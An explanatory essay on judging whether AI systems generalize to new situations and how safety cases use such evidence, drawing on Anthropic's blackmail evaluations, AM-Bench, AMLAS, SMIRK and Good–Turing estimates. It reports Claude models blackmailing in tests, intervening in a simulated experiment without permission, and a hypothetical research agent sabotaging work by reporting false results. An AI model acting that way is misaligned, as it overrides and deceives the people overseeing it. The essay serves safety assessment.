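Kutasov and colleagues say that the models they used were "guaranteed not to be aware of this evaluation scenario", because pretraining ended before Anthropic published it. That is good evidence that pretraining included no reports of the evaluation. But it isn't evidence about fine-tuning, and Anthropic had trained one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the tests. So although Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation, Haiku 4.5's score is poor evidence of generalization.

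The plot was probably familiar as well. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. Science fiction has many machines that resist being switched off. On this account, the model misbehaved partly because the scenario resembled its training data, just as earlier models had played new games badly by treating them as Breakout.

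There is some evidence for this explanation. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on newly written stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, stories and documents about the constitution together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that fiction can influence the behaviour, but they don't show that older fiction caused it.

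### How far the advice was from the tests

The researchers call the advice data much more "out-of-distribution" than the test-like scenarios. They describe the differences clearly but do not measure how far apart the two are. The formats certainly differ greatly, but the data's designers knew which failure they wanted to fix. They first gave Claude a summary of the problem, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. Claude then wrote the dilemmas to test those principles.

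In one published example, chosen at random, a security expert asks whether a power company's automated systems should be able to take more drastic action without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number and says that people at the company should decide. This has little in common with blackmail on the surface, but both situations concern how much an AI should defer to human control. A distance measure based on wording would probably place them much farther apart than one based on the principle at stake.

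Another experiment suggests that format matters too. The researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises used for reinforcement learning, and made the background instructions more varied. The tools were never useful, but the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster. The changes made the exercises both more varied and more like the tests, so it is hard to tell which helped.

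A stronger experiment would have one team write the advice data without knowing which failure another team planned to test, as in SAIL-ON. It could also use several datasets at different distances from the test scenario, measure distance in format and in principle separately, and plot misbehaviour against each. Until someone does this, the results support the claim that advice can improve behaviour in a very different format, but not that it works for unrelated kinds of misbehaviour. The separate assessment is some evidence of a broader effect, though it also covers a limited set of failures.

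### Later Claude models in other tests

*AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, gives results that fit Anthropic's account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and fully explained its reasons in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the change in safety training caused the difference.

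Models still misbehaved in other new scenarios. In the simulated laboratory that Lynch and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. Unlike Gemini, the Claude models always told the team what they had done. This makes their interventions much less serious than secret sabotage or blackmail, but they had no authority to intervene.

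Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one mainly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. We therefore can't infer from the results how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Setting an upper limit on that rate would require a representative sample of the situations the models actually encounter.

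## What evidence a safety case needs

A company that wants to deploy an AI system has to judge from test results like these whether the system is safe enough for a particular use. Many industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future models.

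### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers usually break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. They may also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a step in the argument.

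Suppose a company states that its car is for use on dry roads in daylight. These conditions are the car's operating domain. In 1,000 trials under them, the car stops for a pedestrian every time. The records establish only that it stopped in those trials. To claim that the car will stop for the pedestrians it meets in use, the company has to argue that the trials resemble those encounters. Some owners will also drive at dusk or in the rain, and the trials don't show what happens then. The company needs either evidence that the car can handle those conditions or a way to stop it from operating in them.

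A novelty claim can support both parts of the case. If the car stopped for pedestrians unlike any in its training data, its record inside the operating domain probably doesn't depend on having trained on similar examples. Outside the domain, the same success is useful evidence only if the pedestrians were new in a relevant way. For example, stopping for someone in an unfamiliar coat is little evidence of how the car will perform in rain.

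### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case in six stages, from defining the scope to deployment.

In the fifth stage, verification, a test team has to show that the model generalizes, meaning that it meets its safety requirements on inputs that were not present during development. The team keeps these inputs from the developers and records how it did so, because developers who can see the test cases may fix those cases without solving the wider problem. The team also concentrates on conditions where the model is likely to have difficulty. In one example, a network that predicts stopping distances passes at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rainfall except three, so the testers collect more data around those three points.

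Data withheld from developers can still be similar to the training data. In the protein study, most of the test ligands came out after the training cut-off but closely resembled earlier ones. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence, such as test data from different hospitals, for more critical systems.

AMLAS relies on monitoring to handle conditions outside the operating domain. Developers write down the assumptions behind the model, such as daylight, and the system checks them during use. For example, a self-driving car hands control back to a person if the light falls below a set level. This works well for light, which a sensor can measure. For less obvious changes, AMLAS suggests statistical checks of whether inputs stay close to the training distribution. These checks share the weaknesses of out-of-distribution detectors.

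### The SMIRK case for pedestrian braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published the complete case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They restricted its operating domain to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line.

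The case's novelty claim is unusually clear. The simulator had eight human figures. The team trained the pedestrian recognizer from scratch on three of them, used two for internal tests, and kept the last three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Engineers from another company ran the verification. The training data is public, so anyone can confirm that it contains none of these three figures.

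SMIRK also checks for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how well an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image that seems to show a pedestrian. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and leaves the braking to the driver. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. The table shows the results for verification images of objects within 80 metres.

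| | Recognizer alone | Recognizer and detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The detector removed most of the false positives, including all the cubes and pyramids, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections. All of these were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 showed the road worker.

The road worker was new, so there was some reason for the detector to flag him. But the recognizer had generalized to him almost perfectly, missing him in only 54 of about 67,600 images. SMIRK doesn't brake for objects the detector flags as unfamiliar, so it missed pedestrians the recognizer had correctly identified. The internal tests had given little warning of this, because the detector added only 20 misses on the two figures used there.

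SMIRK still met its requirements. The team allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and with the detector it missed 3.2%. Without the detector, it would have exceeded the limit on false positives. The team reasoned that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but cannot counteract sudden braking. This reasoning depends on the driver paying attention, and the driver of Uber's test car in Tempe was not.

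In the full system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK recognized the pedestrian perfectly in both cases, but there was too little room to stop. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the whole system, even if the model generalizes well.

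### Continued training during deployment

Another way to deal with new situations is to keep training the system on them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent learns through debates, in which AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The sketch rests on four claims:

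1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. An agent with those strategies gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim may fail in new situations, since an agent that was honest in training may behave differently in them. Buhl and colleagues address this with continued training rather than an argument that honesty will generalize. Under their plan, the debates continue during deployment, on the agent's actual answers and actions, and the company retrains the agent at regular intervals, so a kind of situation stays new only until the next round of training.

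Periodic retraining is enough only if the agent can't do much harm between rounds. If a wrong decision costs at most $100 and the company retrains after every 1,000 decisions, it can lose at most $100,000 between rounds. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterward would be too late.

Buhl and colleagues say that the fourth claim, like the third, breaks down where a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 10 on average. The company may be able to accept that rate if sabotage takes 50 wrong actions, but not if it takes one. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method, for instance by applying it to candidate actions before the agent carries any out, but they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques.

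### The 2026 proposals for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually start too late. In most of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the case, and much of the confidence comes from design decisions throughout development. By this standard, success in a new scenario is much better evidence if the developer can also show what in the training produced it. Anthropic partly did this in its blackmail research by comparing training methods and finding which ones changed the behaviour.

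Their sample argument covers models that only appear to be aligned and models that help people build weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Someone also has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk and document the decision. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

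Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional approach fits AI badly. Engineers specify what a railway signal will do before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer, so evaluators can only compare the model with an existing system or with people. Finally, a company may build its product on another company's model, which the supplier can update without notice. Each novelty claim covers only one version of a model, so if a hospital's supplier replaces the model, the hospital's evidence of generalization no longer applies to the system it is using.

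### Estimating the rate of unseen situations

A safety case also has to estimate how often the system will meet something new. Suppose that a company's delivery robots have logged 10,000 encounters with obstacles, and that the company has sorted these into types. If 120 types occur exactly once, the Good–Turing formula estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type as

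f₁ / n = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%,

where f₁ is the number of types that occur once and n is the number of encounters. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

We can see why it works by removing each encounter from the log in turn and checking whether the other 9,999 include its type. For exactly 120 encounters, they don't, so 1.2% of the encounters would have been new, given all the others.

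The algebra is also short. A type with probability p is absent from n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen types is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

If encounters are independent draws in a fixed context, the expected number of types that occur exactly once in n + 1 encounters is Σ (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of each type. Dividing this by n + 1 gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the last encounter is of a type not seen in the first n. *Forking* (2026) states this identity. Raw frequencies would be useless here because they assign all the probability to types already in the log, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out.

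The 1.2% is a total for all unseen types, so the company can't tell from it how likely or how dangerous any one type is. A type absent from the log can also be present in the rest of the training data, so the company still has to search that data before it calls an encounter new to the robot.

The estimate depends heavily on how the company defines a type. If every encounter with a person counts as the same type, almost nothing is unseen, but if the type includes coat colour, nearly every encounter may be unique and the estimate approaches 100%. As with other novelty labels, the company should set the definitions in advance and base them on differences that change what the system should do.

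Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the idea to machine learning in *Blind-Spot Mass* and show this effect. They divided recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 1,533 short windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples.

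With still finer types, about 95% of a second set of motion data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The researchers found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning. But finer or coarser types would have changed both figures, so the match may be a coincidence. The researchers also calculated these shares directly from the observed frequencies, so the results don't test the Good–Turing formula.

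The formula also assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the robots encounter the same folding sign at a street market 20 times in one morning, the log contains 20 examples of a type that should count only once. The log then has too few types that occur only once, so the estimate is too low.

A change in where the robots work can matter even more. Suppose that 9,500 of the encounters took place in town and included 95 types that occurred only once, while the other 500 took place in villages and included 25 such types. The estimated rate of unseen types is then 1% for the town and 5% for the villages. If half of next year's encounters are in villages, the overall rate will be about 3%, not 1.2%.

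### The bound for zero failures

The company also needs to know how often the robots fail in new situations. Suppose that they pass 60 independent new scenarios without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If the robots pass all 60 new scenarios, their failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so the robots would have to pass about 3,000 new scenarios without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7%.

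The scenarios have to be independent, so the effective number is often much smaller than the total. Sixty variants of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single test. SMIRK's verification data contains over 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they show only three new figures. Even if the recognizer had made no mistakes, three successes could not rule out a failure rate as high as 63% for new figures.

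### Scenarios chosen by testers

The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the new situations the system will meet. Testers rarely choose scenarios that way. They can test only what they think of, and they tend to choose what is easy to stage or simulate.

Suppose 70% of the new situations the robot meets in use involve unusual objects and 30% involve unusual behaviour, such as someone walking backwards while filming. The robot never fails in the situations with unusual objects but fails in 40% of those with unusual behaviour, so its overall failure rate is 12%. If the testers stage 60 scenarios with unusual objects, the robot will pass them all, and the calculation will wrongly suggest a rate below 5%.

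Testers who look for failures can instead make a system seem worse than it is. A third approach is to cover many combinations of conditions. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible combinations to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values appears at least once. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one. Four of the 25 scenarios also used a figure from the training data.

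Scenarios taken from actual use are better. Hawkins and colleagues describe shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside a stable one that stays in charge. In another of their examples, a hospital tries out a diagnostic system for six months while doctors make all the decisions. Evaluators can then count every new situation that turns up. This takes time, because if 1.2% of encounters involve a new situation, collecting 60 of them requires about 5,000 encounters.

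### A sample argument

Suppose that the robot company wants to stop sending supervisors out with its robots. Its argument might look like this.

The claim is that, in daylight on snow-free pavements in one town, version 4.2 stops for or safely avoids obstacles of types absent from its driving data as of 1 March. An obstacle's type depends on its size and movement and on the pavement's surface and free width. The company fixed these criteria before the trial.

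The evidence has four parts:

1. In a supervised trial in March and April, the robots had 5,300 encounters, of which 64 were of types absent from the earlier log. This is what the Good–Turing estimate of 1.2% predicted.
2. An auditor searched all the driving data, including simulations, and found matches for four of the 64, leaving 60. To test the search, the auditor also ran it on 60 encounters with known matches, and it found 57 of them.
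3. The robots handled all 60 new encounters without a supervisor stepping in, so the failure rate is at most about 5% at 95% confidence.
4. The robots move at walking pace, and a bumper switch cuts the motor on contact, so most failures would cause a blocked pavement or a light knock.

If the fleet has 50,000 encounters a month, about 600 will be of new types, and up to 29 of those could end in failure. The case is acceptable only if the town can tolerate 29 minor failures a month, so the fourth piece of evidence is as important as the others.

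Critics would probably object first that the definition of a type does not record whether a person can see the robot. A blind pedestrian may not step aside, and if the robot relies on people doing so, the 60 successes may not have tested how it handles someone who stays in its way. The trial also took place in spring, so it didn't include fallen leaves or Halloween costumes.

The auditor also could not search the web images on which a supplier had pretrained the camera software, so the claim covers how the robot drives but not whether the camera software had been trained on images of such objects. A simple rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within two metres might have passed most of the same tests. If so, the tests are weaker evidence of generalization, but the company could install the rule, which could improve the safety case.

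The company should also say in advance what would make it withdraw the claim and bring back the supervisors:

- It retrains the robots, or the supplier updates the camera software.
- A robot injures someone in a new type of encounter.
- New types make up more than 2% of encounters in any month.
- Someone finds earlier matches for so many of the 60 encounters that the bound rises above 7%. With 20 matches, for example, 40 encounters remain and the bound is 7.2%.

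### Kinds of evidence, ranked

The table ranks evidence that a scenario was new by how much it rules out, starting with the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system still succeeds after retraining without similar material | That this material explains the success | Related material that the filter missed | All training data, and the means to retrain |
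| A search of all training data, with a reader checking the candidates | Matches of the kinds that the search can find | Reformulations that the reader fails to recognize | All training data |
| The scenario arose after the developer froze the weights | Training on this particular event | Training on similar earlier events | Dated records of versions and run-time inputs |
| A search of a random sample | Common, scattered matches | Rare or clustered matches | The sample |
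| A negative exposure test | Strongly memorized wording, if the test is powerful enough | Paraphrases and texts seen once | The model's outputs, sometimes with probabilities |
| An alarm from a detector | Very little without other evidence | Any familiar input that the detector wrongly flags | The detector and its error rates |
| An opinion formed after the outcome | Nothing | Everything | None |

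The ranking is not strict. A date after the weights were frozen rules out less than a full search does, but with more certainty, so it helps to have both. The ranking also covers only evidence that a scenario was new. The best evidence of the failure rate in new scenarios is a representative sample from actual use.

The strongest evidence requires access to all the training data, which usually only the developer has. A developer's own search of that data is useful, but the developer benefits from finding nothing. An independent auditor should be able to run the search, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and check that the data is complete. Lee and colleagues propose a similar division of work. Developers build the safety case, a government body or accredited third party checks that the evidence is authentic, and oversight bodies can consult a registry of approved versions.

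Developers shouldn't have access to the test data before the test. A company that builds on another firm's model may have no access to the training data. If so, it has to get an audit from its supplier or leave the novelty claim out of its safety case.

### Relying on generalization or limiting use

Some engineers would rather not rely on generalization at all. They would restrict the system to thoroughly tested conditions, monitor those conditions, and switch to a safe fallback when they change. This approach has strong advantages. The zero-failure bound shows that even a modest claim about new situations takes many tests to support, and 60 successes are far too few when a single failure could kill many people. A light sensor, by contrast, can enforce a daylight rule without anyone having to search the training data.

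But restricting a system's operating domain does not remove its need to generalize. Even on SMIRK's empty road, the recognizer had to detect people who were not in its training data. The crash in Tempe happened on a route that Uber's cars had driven many times. A general-purpose language model has no narrow operating domain, since users can ask it almost anything.

A fallback also has to be safe. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a car in the fast lane can't safely switch itself off, and a driver who has been reading for an hour may not be ready to take over. A monitor that is too sensitive can also cause the failures it is supposed to prevent, as SMIRK's detector did with the road worker.

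The sketch by Buhl and colleagues combines the two approaches. The agent keeps training during deployment but works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run. This seems the right general pattern. A company can rely on generalization for variations that are frequent, can be sampled in actual use, and do little harm if the system fails on them. Where one failure would be catastrophic, the company should rely on restrictions and fallbacks that work even if the system does not generalize. If it has none, it should not deploy the system for that use.
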